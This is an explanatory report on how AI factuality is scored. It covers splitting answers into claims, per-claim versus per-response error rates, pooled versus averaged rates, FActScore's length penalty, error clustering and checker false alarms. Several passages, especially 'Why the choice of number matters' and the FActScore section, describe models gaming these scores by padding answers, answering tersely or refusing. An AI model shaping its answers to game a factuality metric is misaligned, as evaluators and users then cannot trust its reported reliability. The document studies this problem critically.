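# Per-claim and per-response error rates for AI answers, and how answer length can game them

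## How an AI answer is split into claims and checked

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements, and factuality evaluation measures how often. A one-word answer is either right or wrong, so the error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. Long answers, such as a biography or an explanation of a tax rule, are harder to score because most are partly right. An evaluator can report the share of individual statements that are false, or the share of answers that contain at least one false statement. Some scores, such as F1 at K, also measure how much an answer covers.

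To measure these error rates, a person or a program usually splits the answer into short statements, looks for evidence on each one, and counts the verdicts. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "Decompose-Then-Verify", and *TriQua* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for long text. In this report, a response is everything the system writes in reply to one prompt, and a claim is one statement, extracted from a response, that a checker can test for truth.

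### From text to claims

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits answers into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, because whole sentences are too coarse to judge. In the biographies it studied, written by ChatGPT and two other systems, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported with unsupported information. A judge who must give such a sentence a single verdict can call it false, which ignores the true parts, or call it partially supported, a label on which judges may well disagree.

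*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for truthfulness standards for AI systems, points out that a single statement can make many claims, and that an evaluator might have to assess an entire book. It suggests working out what a text claims before judging whether those claims are true. Different judges then start from the same list of claims, outsiders can see what the evaluators decided at each step, and engineers can automate one step before they know how to automate the other.

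Today a language model normally does the splitting. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the standard pipeline: one model breaks each sentence into claims, a retrieval module searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim, another model labels the claim using that evidence, and a last step combines the labels. Each claim has to make sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that the method of Min and colleagues had produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which is hard to check without knowing who "his" refers to. Song and colleagues' tool, VeriScore, reads a few neighbouring sentences to fill in the names. It also extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out advice, fiction and opinion. The number of claims it extracts depends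 heavily on the kind of text, with about two per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories.

Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder, because language has no natural unit of information. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim with three parts, each of which needs support. *TriQua* criticizes this kind of bundling because one wrong year makes the whole claim count as wrong, including the correct part about who founded the company. Claims can also be split too finely. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier automatic checker, had extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the share of supported claims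 depends on the splitting method.

Automatic splitters stay close to the text but seem less consistent from run to run. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that 409 were faithful to the response and that the splitter had missed only three claims. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues scored the same responses twice with VeriScore, and the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. Even a faithful list may therefore be only one of several that the splitter could have returned.

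### From claims to verdicts

Checking a claim requires a source of evidence. Min and colleagues hired annotators to compare each fact with the English Wikipedia and mark it as supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. A biography contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, depending on the system, and annotation cost about $4 per biography. That cost makes automation appealing, and Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker whose best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. VeriScore uses the open web as evidence. It enters each claim as a Google Search query and gives up to ten results to a language model, which judges the claim.

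A claim is supported if the checker finds that the evidence bears it out. The evidence usually doesn't show that the remaining claims are false. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, and the annotators found 176 (55%) supported. The evidence contradicted only nine of the other 144 and was inconclusive for 135, often because no search result mentioned some part of the claim. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category.

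A true claim that the search fails to confirm therefore gets the same label as a false one, as Amatya and colleagues point out. They also audited VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims. Where their two annotators agreed, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and only 65% of its rejections. When they checked long biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points, though the text was the same. An "error rate" from this kind of checker measures unconfirmed claims and probably overstates the number of false ones. The worked examples that follow count every unsupported claim as false, since the arithmetic is the same either way.

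### Counting the verdicts

Let T be the number of claims in a response and S the number of supported claims. Then T − S claims are false. Factual precision is S/T, and the per-claim error rate is (T − S)/T, which is one minus factual precision.

Suppose someone asks a system for a short biography of Marie Curie, and the response comes apart into ten claims:

1. Marie Curie was a physicist.
2. Marie Curie was a chemist.
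3. Marie Curie came from Warsaw.
4. Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891.
5. Marie Curie married Pierre Curie in 1895.
6. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered polonium.
7. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium.
8. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
9. Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
10. Marie Curie died in 1944.

The last claim is false, since Curie died in 1934. So T = 10, S = 9, and the response contains T − S = 1 error. Factual precision is 90% and the per-claim error rate is 10%. Under an any-error rule, which counts a response as wrong if it contains any false claim, the whole biography counts as wrong.

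If the system writes a hundred biographies, each with nine true claims and one false one, its per-claim error rate is still 10%. Its errors per response, the average number of false claims in a response, is 1. Its per-response error rate, the share of responses with at least one false claim, is 100%.

The example also shows that the per-claim error rate depends on how finely the splitter divides the answer. A coarser splitter might join claims 1 and 2, and claims 6 and 7, leaving eight claims, one of them false, for an error rate of 12.5%. A finer one might separate every date from its event, so that "Marie Curie moved to Paris" and "the move took place in 1891" count separately. Claims 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10 would each become two, raising T to 15 and lowering the rate to 6.7%, even though one of the added claims is simply that Marie Curie died. The biography contains one mistake however it is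 split, so the any-error verdict stays the same.

This count does not measure what the response leaves out. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of what a good answer should contain that the response includes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats coverage and the correctness of the claims as the two halves of reliability. The Curie biography omits her work with mobile X-ray units in the First World War, but this does not change any of the figures above. Min and colleagues give a worse case, a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but never explains how Mary returned to the line of succession and became queen.

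### Why the choice of number matters

A researcher comparing two systems can report several of these figures, but someone who certifies systems has to set a limit. Evans and colleagues imagine a body that tests AI systems before release and certifies as truthful only those that meet a given standard. Part of the standard would be the average number of "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They note that a certifier could take that average per claim, per word, per question or per conversation. This choice can determine whether a system passes. With a limit of 10%, the system that wrote the hundred biographies just passes if the limit applies to claims, but fails if it applies to responses, because every response contains an error.

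The ranking of real systems can also depend on whether errors are counted per item or per response. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five language models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five as a share of all packages named (5.02%, nearly tied with two others) but the lowest as a share of responses (2.15%). This is mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts, and a refusal counts as a response but cannot contain an invented package.

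The public often sees only a single figure. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, it said the model makes about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on an internal test built from conversations in which users had flagged errors (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, 2026). That may well be a real gain for users, but "half as many mistakes" could refer to mistakes per response or per claim. If a system used to write twenty claims with two false ones and now writes ten with one false, it makes half as many mistakes per response, but its per-claim error rate is still 10%. Shorter answers are a possible explanation for Sol's result, since OpenAI also expected its answers to contain fewer low-value details.

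Publishing accuracy rankings gives developers who want the top place a reason to ship a model that guesses. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticizes most scoreboards for ranking models by accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly, because a wrong answer is worse than no answer. On one test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model has an accuracy of 24%, slightly above the 22% of the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives wrong answers to 75% of the questions, compared with 26% for the newer model.

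The same pressure would apply more directly to a truthfulness certificate, because developers can train a model on the evaluator's own score. Evans and colleagues expected developers to do this. They predicted that if the evaluator divides falsehoods by total claims, padding an answer with obviously true claims would improve its score. Terse answering lowers the number of falsehoods by leaving out useful content, so that fewer claims can be wrong. Evans and colleagues describe the problem as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Five years later, Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five published methods for improving factuality and concluded that the training signals mostly rewarded length, format or brevity. They wrote of automatic factuality scores, "These scores alone should not certify a system's factual reliability."

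A certifier still has to publish something, and a low rate of falsehood is worth asking for. The choice of rate depends on which one tracks the falsehoods users actually encounter, and which one a developer can improve without making the answers more useful.

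## The share of claims that are false

The per-claim error rate for a single response is the number of false claims divided by the number of claims checked. Subtracting this rate from one gives factual precision, which Jiang and colleagues call the most widely used indicator of factuality. A test usually involves hundreds of responses, and evaluators combine the results in two ways that can give quite different figures.

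### Pooled and averaged rates

For the pooled rate, the evaluator puts the claims from all responses together and divides the number of false claims by the total. For the averaged rate, the evaluator works out each response's own error rate and takes the mean. If response i contains Tᵢ claims, of which Fᵢ are false, and there are n responses, then:

pooled rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

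averaged rate = (F₁/T₁ + F₂/T₂ + … + Fₙ/Tₙ) / n

Suppose a system writes two responses, one with 100 claims, 10 of them false, and one with 5 claims, all true. The pooled rate is 10/105, or 9.5%, which is the chance that a claim picked at random from all 105 is false. The averaged rate is the mean of 10% and 0%, or 5%, which is the chance of picking a false claim if you first pick one of the two responses at random and then pick a claim at random from it.

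The two rates can also rank systems differently. Suppose a second system answers the same two prompts with 7 false claims out of 100 and 1 out of 5. Its pooled rate is 8/105, or 7.6%, which is better than the first system's 9.5%. Its averaged rate is the mean of 7% and 20%, or 13.5%, which is much worse than the first system's 5%. The one error in the short response adds ten percentage points to the averaged rate but less than one point to the pooled rate.

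The gap between the two rates has an exact formula. Write r for a response's own error rate, so that F = T × r. The pooled rate is then the mean of T × r divided by the mean of T. Since the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance,

pooled rate = averaged rate + Cov(T, r) / mean(T)

In the first example, the covariance is 2.375 and the mean length is 52.5 claims, so the gap is 2.375 / 52.5 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The gap is zero if all responses have the same number of claims, or if length and error rate are uncorrelated. The pooled rate is higher than the averaged rate if longer responses tend to have higher error rates, and lower if they tend to have lower ones.

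### Informative cluster size

The same problem comes up in medical statistics, where data often come in groups of unequal size, such as teeth within patients or pups within litters. Statisticians call these groups clusters, and call cluster size "informative" when it is related to the outcome. In *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) give the example of a dental study in which the patients with the fewest teeth tend to have the worst ones. If one patient has 28 teeth, 2 of them decayed, and another has 4 teeth, 2 of them decayed, then 12.5% of all the teeth are decayed, but the average across patients is 28.6%. Both figures are correct. The first describes what Seaman and colleagues call the population of all members, where every tooth has the same weight, and the second describes the population of typical members, where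 every patient has the same weight.

In an AI test, the responses are the clusters and the claims are the members, and the gap could be in either direction. Long responses may contain more errors towards the end, after the well-known facts have been used up. Short responses may also be less reliable, for example because the system knows little about an obscure person. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment, mentions differences in staff experience between large and small hospitals as one cause of informative cluster size. The subject's fame could play a similar role in biographies, since it may affect both the length of the response and its accuracy.

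A researcher could describe the same training run as a slight improvement or a slight setback, depending on whether they use the pooled or the averaged error rate. In a real case, Amatya and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, write biographies, which averaged 27.6 claims, 12.0 of them supported. The pooled error rate was therefore 56.5%, while the averaged rate was 64.9%. After training with FLAME, one of the five methods they tested, the pooled rate fell to 54.9% but the averaged rate rose to 66.2%. Both changes are small, and the rise in the averaged rate is not statistically significant.

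Part of the gap between the two versions may come from responses that contain no claims. Their error rate is 0/0, so averaging across responses requires a rule for handling them, whereas they don't affect the pooled rate. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero. This choice matters most for FAITH, a training method that left the model giving very short answers, many without a checkable claim. On a set of fact-seeking instructions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when responses without claims were included and 78.1% when they were excluded.

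Which rate is better depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for cluster trials, lets investigators choose the weighting when they define their summary. They can weight individuals equally, or weight clusters equally if they care about the effect on clusters. Similarly, the pooled rate suits someone who extracts thousands of claims from AI answers to fill a database, and the averaged rate suits someone who cares about the typical answer. Because there is no formal test for informative cluster size, *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* recommends comparing the two estimates directly. An AI evaluator can do the same, and the comparison needs no new verdicts because both rates come from the same ones.

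### FActScore

The per-claim rate in its current form goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. Some earlier work had counted a text as supported only if every part of it was. In the paper's opening example, one biography has 66.7% of its facts supported and another has 10%, and the strict rule gives both a score of zero. FActScore gives partial credit instead:

f(y) = supported facts in response y / all facts in response y

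FActScore = the mean of f(y) over the prompts that the system answered

This is the averaged version, so one minus FActScore is the averaged per-claim error rate. Within a response every fact has the same weight.

For the human evaluation, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people evenly across five levels of fame and four world regions. They asked three systems of the time for biographies: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Their results, in percent, were:

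| System | FActScore | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 |

The formula leaves out refusals. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts and scored 58.3% on those. Min and colleagues note that declining to answer presumably improves precision, since a system can decline where it would have made mistakes. Counting refusals as zero would lower ChatGPT's score to 50.0% and shrink its lead over InstructGPT from about 16 points to about 8.

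In a later replication, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* rescored the biographies that Min and colleagues had released for a larger automatic evaluation, but also ran refusals such as "I'm sorry" through the step that splits answers into claims. ChatGPT's score fell from 60.4% to 52.2%, while the score of Alpaca 7B, an open model that never refused, hardly changed (from 36.5% to 36.9%). The treatment of refusals therefore probably accounts for most of ChatGPT's drop.

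Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score even when they are true. Some depend on an earlier mistake. One biography wrongly gave a singer a role in a television programme, and the annotators marked the further claim that the programme is a TV show as irrelevant. Others are about the wrong subject, which happened often with PerplexityAI because it copied unrelated search results. More than half of the facts that lowered PerplexityAI's score were irrelevant rather than unsupported. Excluding irrelevant facts would raise its score from 71.5% to roughly 85%. The 28.5% "error rate" that a reader might derive from its FActScore therefore mixes false statements with irrelevant ones.

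The formula doesn't penalize very short responses, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its score by generating fewer facts. The scoring software that Min (2023) released adds a penalty for responses with fewer than ten facts (ten facts is about two sentences). If such a response has n facts, the software multiplies its precision by e^(1 − 10/n), which is 0.78 for eight facts, 0.37 for five and 0.02 for two. The software then averages the resulting scores over all responses.

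A response with five claims, all of them true, thus scores 36.8%, less than a response with eleven claims of which six are false (45.5%). In the first example of this section, the penalty would lower the average precision from 95% to 63% with the same claims and verdicts. According to the documentation, the penalty rarely changes the ranking of systems unless some of them always write very short responses. Users can switch the penalty off, and the software also reports the score without it. A penalized FActScore is not a share of claims, so subtracting it from 100% does not give an error rate.

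Newer tools have replaced FActScore for text other than biographies. Amatya and colleagues explain that FActScore's way of extracting claims works only for biographies. SAFE extended the method to other subjects and added a step that discards irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues argued that this step also discards many claims worth checking, and VeriScore omits it. In 2026, Amatya and colleagues chose VeriScore as the single measure for all five training methods, but they still used FActScore's biography prompts as one of their tests.

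### How splitting changes the rate

As the Marie Curie example showed, the rate depends on how finely the splitter divides a text. One of the examples in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* is the sentence "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967." A rule that keeps an event together with its date or its place gives two claims:

1. Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea.
2. Song Kang-ho was born in 1967.

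The paper's own rule allows each claim only one property of one thing, or one relation between two things. It gives five:

1. Song Kang-ho was born.
2. Song Kang-ho's birth occurred in Gongju.
3. Song Kang-ho's birth occurred in South Korea.
4. Song Kang-ho's birth occurred in 1967.
5. Gongju is in South Korea.

If only the year is wrong, the error rate is 50% under the first rule and 20% under the second. Finer splitting can also count one mistake twice. If the sentence's only mistake were placing Gongju in Japan, claims 3 and 5 of the longer list would both be false, and the error rate would be 40%.

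Methods can disagree more about how many claims a longer sentence contains. The paper also has a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, which mentions his early talent, his bachelor's and master's degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948, and the institute's present name. The table shows how many claims five methods extract from that sentence, how many of those claims include the year, and what the error rate would be if the year were the only mistake.

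| Splitting method | Claims | Claims with the year | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| FActScore's prompt | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| The paper's own prompt | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| The authors, by hand | 12 | 2 | 17% |

FActScore's prompt and the paper's own prompt both produce nine claims, but the error rate is three times as high under the paper's prompt, so the rate depends on more than the number of claims. A detail that the splitter puts in several claims affects the rate more than a detail it puts in only one.

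These differences largely even out over many responses. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* applied six splitting methods to the same biographies, which twelve models had written about 500 people. The five methods that prompt a language model to split the sentence produced between 20.2 and 43.5 claims per biography, but their average FActScores ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The coarsest and finest of these methods both gave 33.0%. Finer splitting increases the numbers of true and false claims in similar proportion, so a system's average can stay about the same even if the rates for single sentences change a lot.

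Individual systems' scores changed more than the average did. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT by 3.9 points with the paper's own prompt and lost to it by 0.4 points with the WiCE prompt. The sixth method, which builds claims from a grammatical parse, lowered the average score to 24.1% and ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4, the reverse of their order under the other methods. It sometimes produced claims that were not in the text, such as "Rights are civil". The paper recommends removing any claim that the original sentence does not support. Doing so raised the parser's average to only 27.6%, still far below the others.

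Human judgment does not settle how finely to split claims either. When annotators corrected the automatic splits for Min and colleagues, they split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical answers, deliberately uses two rules. It divides a sentence that lists three side effects into three claims if the sentence comes from a consumer health answer, but its default for clinical case descriptions is one claim per sentence.

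The choice of splitter also determines whether FActScore's length penalty applies. The Marie Curie biography in the previous section has one mistake and can be split into 8, 10 or 15 claims. With 10 or 15 claims, the penalty doesn't apply and the biography scores 90% or 93%. With 8 claims, its precision is 87.5%, which the penalty lowers to 68%.

An error rate therefore needs to be reported with the method used to split answers into claims. Without it, a limit such as "at most 5% false claims" means little. Using the same method for two systems makes their error rates comparable, but a different method might have reversed a close result, such as the one between Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT.

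### What a per-claim rate leaves open

The per-claim error rate estimates how likely a claim is to be false if a reader knows only which system wrote it. It depends on the mix of prompts. In the evaluation by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. Its overall score of 58.3% applies to a user who asks about obscure people as often as famous ones, and most users probably don't.

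The rate also does not show how many errors a response contains. In the automatic evaluation published with Min's software, two open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, had almost the same precision, 39.7% and 38.9%. But Alpaca's biographies averaged 17.4 facts and Vicuna's 45.6, which works out to roughly 10 unsupported facts per biography for Alpaca and 28 for Vicuna. Vicuna also supplied more than twice as many supported facts, so its biographies may still be more useful. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the average number of facts and the share of refusals next to the score, which lets readers estimate these counts.

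Finally, the same per-claim error rate can result from different distributions of errors. Suppose ten responses make ten claims each, and ten of the hundred claims are false. The error rate is 10%, whether it is pooled across all claims or averaged across responses. Each response could contain one false claim, or one response could contain all ten. A user who reads one response chosen at random is certain to see an error in the first case and has a one in ten chance of seeing one in the second.

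## The chance that a response contains any error

The per-response error rate is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. Calculating it from a per-claim rate therefore also requires knowing how many claims a response makes and whether errors tend to occur together.

### Converting one rate into the other

The simplest case is the one where errors are independent. Each claim is false with probability p, whatever happens with the other claims. A claim is then true with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in a response are true with probability (1 − p)^n. Otherwise the response contains at least one error, so:

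per-response error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The rate rises quickly with the number of claims:

| Per-claim error rate | 10 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

Responses with 50 claims are not unusual. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI agents on 230 real finance questions, and the average number of claims per response ranged from 28 to 127, depending on the agent.

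Someone who sets a limit on the per-response rate can turn the formula round to find the per-claim rate it requires:

p = 1 − (1 − limit)^(1/n)

To keep errors out of 95% of 50-claim responses, a system needs a per-claim error rate of about 0.1%. With 10-claim responses, 0.5% is enough. When the allowed share of responses with errors is small, like the 5% here, dividing it by the number of claims gives nearly the same answer.

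### When errors are not independent

If all responses have the same number of claims, it is possible to say something without assuming independence. The average number of errors per response is np. Every response with an error contains at least one, so the share of such responses can't be higher than np (or 100%, if np is more than one). No response contains more than n errors, so the share can't be lower than np/n, which is p. Therefore:

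p ≤ per-response error rate ≤ min(1, np)

These bounds are wide. If 2% of claims are false and each response contains 50 claims, the per-response rate could be anything from 2% to 100%. It is 2% if one response in fifty is entirely false and the rest are entirely true, and 100% if every response contains exactly one error.

Statisticians often model the cases in between with the beta-binomial model, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends for AI test results that come in groups. In this model, each response has its own error rate, and these rates vary around a mean of p. Each claim in a response is false with probability equal to that response's rate, independently of the other claims. The within-response correlation describes how much the rates vary. At 0, all responses have the same rate and the simple formula applies, and at 1, every response is either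 entirely true or entirely false.

For a per-claim rate of 2% and 50 claims per response, the model gives:

| Within-response correlation | Responses with an error | Average errors in those responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 12 |
| 1 | 2% | 50 |

In every row, the system averages one error per response. Even a correlation of 0.2 cuts the per-response rate from 64% to 20%, because each true claim makes it more likely that the response is one of the reliable ones. The first claim has a 2% chance of being false, but if the first ten are all true, the chance for the eleventh is only about 0.6%. About two-thirds of responses have an individual error rate below 0.1%, and a small number of bad responses contain most of the errors.

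If responses differ in length, the pooled per-claim error rate can exceed the per-response rate. Suppose a system writes nine responses with 5 claims each, all true, and one response with 55 claims, 20 of them false. The pooled rate is 20/100, or 20%, but the per-response rate is 10% because only one response in ten contains an error. Averaging each response's own error rate gives 3.6%. This average can never exceed the per-response rate, because a response without errors counts as 0% and a response with errors counts as at most 100%.

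All five models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* had a lower error rate per response than per package. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist, but only 2.2% to 3.4% of their responses contained such a package. Refusals explain part of the gap for GPT-5.4-mini but can explain little of it for Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused 1.27% of prompts and had error rates of 3.63% per package and 2.34% per response. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap was much wider for JavaScript (2.04% and 0.69%) than for Python (4.38% and 4.15%), probably because many JavaScript answers name no package.

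### Do errors cluster in practice?

Zhou and colleagues published the figures needed to test the independence assumption. One of their agents, GPT-5.6 Sol running in agent software called Pi, averaged 49.2 claims per response. Of these claims, 3.52% were confirmed by neither the agent's research record nor outside evidence. If these unconfirmed claims were independent, about 83% of responses would contain at least one. Only 24.8% did, and those responses averaged about seven each. The worst-affected tenth of the questions accounted for 89% of all unconfirmed claims. Accounting for differences in response length would lower the 83% somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The agent answered 15% of the questions without any recorded search or other tool use, and many of the unconfirmed claims may come from those responses.

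Claims that the evidence contradicts seem to cluster less. Zhou and colleagues call a claim hallucinated only if the agent's record does not support it and outside evidence refutes it. The agent DuMate averaged 38.7 claims per response, of which 2.38% were hallucinated. If hallucinations were independent of one another, 61% of its responses would contain at least one, but only 41.7% did.

In short legal answers, assuming that errors are independent can be a good approximation. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. One of them, built on GPT-4, answered 149 questions about the EU's data protection law, averaging 6.9 claims per answer. In total, 33 of its claims (about 3.2%) were unsupported. At that rate, the formula predicts errors in 20% of answers, and 30 of the 149 answers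 (20.1%) contained at least one. Errors were more clustered when a system built on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about a national civil code. The formula predicted errors in 63% of its answers, but 46% contained them.

The formula overestimated the per-response rate by a factor of three for one agent and was almost exactly right for another system, so it can't replace a direct count.

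### Do early errors cause later ones?

Errors might cluster for two reasons. A system may have little information about a topic, so all its claims on that topic are likely to be false. Or one false claim may lead the system to make others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), which studied ChatGPT and GPT-4, called the second process "hallucination snowballing". It suggested that this happens because models learn to continue a text in a way that is consistent with what came before, including their own mistakes.

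ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found a pattern that looks like snowballing. They gave 16 small open models 600 long questions, each asking for five facts about one topic. Accuracy on the next fact fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four correct ones. But a model that has just got three facts about a topic wrong probably doesn't know the topic well, so the same pattern could appear without any snowballing.

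Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tried to separate the two explanations by looking only at responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims. A claim was still more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported one, by a factor that grew from 1.08 in the smallest model tested to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. In the larger model, the chance was roughly 50% after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. Mixed responses can still differ in difficulty, so Chakrabarti also steered the model as it wrote. After a first unsupported claim, the model was steered away from words on which it and a stronger model disagreed unusually strongly. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%, but some of that reduction may come from the stronger model's knowledge rather than from stopping a chain of errors.

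A more direct experiment found almost no snowballing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, changed a correct detail in the first sentence to a false one, such as a wrong birth date, and let the model continue. The share of supported claims in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the sentences after the first, it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. In unaltered biographies, the correlation between errors in adjacent claims was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. This calculation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it leaves out the clustering of errors in biographies of people who are harder to write about.

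Whether a model reasons before it answers matters here. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks with many turns and found that they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking on. Chakrabarti ran every model with thinking off. The effect has not disappeared everywhere, though. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into the conversation before asking seven open models multiple-choice questions, and more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

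Errors still cluster in the responses of recent models, as the financial test from November 2026 shows. It is less certain that early errors cause much of that clustering. In models that reason and search, uneven knowledge and research are probably the larger causes.

### What the measure captures and what it misses

The per-response rate is the right figure, rather than the per-claim rate, when one error is enough to spoil an answer. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a California lawyer whom an appeals court fined $5,000 for citing a case that does not exist. That one citation was enough for the fine, however many of the filing's other statements were accurate. One invented software package can also spoil an answer, because an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install it.

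But a per-response rate counts a response as wrong whether it contains one error or twenty. Hobbs and Hinson also mention a federal case in which eight of nine citations produced by a law firm's AI tool were fictitious, and this rate would count that filing and the California one equally. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of questions about documents, Gemini and ChatGPT each hallucinated in 40% of their responses, but the affected responses contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini and 1.5 for ChatGPT. Three of the systems that Das and colleagues tested each had errors in 30 of 149 answers about data protection law, but their total numbers of unsupported claims were 33, 43 and 51.

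Halving the errors in the worst responses would not change the per-response rate unless some of those responses ended up with none, so the rate can miss large improvements in responses that contain many mistakes.

The per-response error rate also penalizes thorough answers. If two systems each get 1% of their claims wrong, and one makes 10 independent claims per response while the other makes 50, their per-response rates are 10% and 39%. The second system gives users five times as much information at the same reliability. Zhou and colleagues found this effect when they divided responses from one agent, Kimi K3, into four groups by length. The share of responses with an unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the shortest group to 81% in the longest, although the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

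When responses differ in length, equal per-response rates can hide a large difference in reliability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in Pi, and DuMate both had hallucinations in 41.7% of their responses to the financial questions. But a claim by DuMate was almost four times as likely to be hallucinated (2.38% against 0.62%). The per-response rates were equal because DeepSeek averaged 126.8 claims per response and DuMate 38.7.

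Longer responses score worse partly because their claims are less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500, and they concluded that the model was running out of facts it could state reliably. But even a system that was equally reliable at every length would be more likely to make at least one error when it wrote more, so a developer could improve its score just by making it write less.

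### When the checker is wrong

A checker's mistakes affect the per-response error rate much more than the per-claim rate. Suppose each response contains 50 claims, all true, and the checker wrongly flags 1% of true claims. If its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, of the responses, while the measured per-claim error rate will be only 1%.

Veterinarians have the same problem when they test whole herds of cattle. *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols*, a study of bovine tuberculosis in the UK, considers a test that gives a false positive for one healthy cow in a thousand. In a healthy herd of 50, the chance of exactly one false positive is about 1 in 20. In a healthy herd of 600, it is about 1 in 3, and the chance of exactly two is about 1 in 10.

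False alarms also make good and bad systems look more alike. If two systems each make 50 claims per response, and one gets 0.1% of its claims wrong while the other gets 1% wrong, their true per-response error rates are 5% and 39%. With a checker that catches every false claim but also flags 1% of the true ones, the measured rates are about 42% and 63%. The first system meets the 5% limit from earlier, but it would fail the test because of the false alarms. To flag fewer than 5% of flawless responses, the checker would have to flag no more than one true claim in a thousand.

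Current checkers are far from that. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial models as checkers on 29,320 claims that people had already labelled, and each model rejected about 11% of the supported claims. At that rate, 69% of error-free responses with ten claims would fail. Benchmark claims may be harder to judge than most, but experts also disagree with each other. Zhou and colleagues had pairs of financial experts check claims that the agents' own research did not support, and the paired experts agreed on 90% of them.

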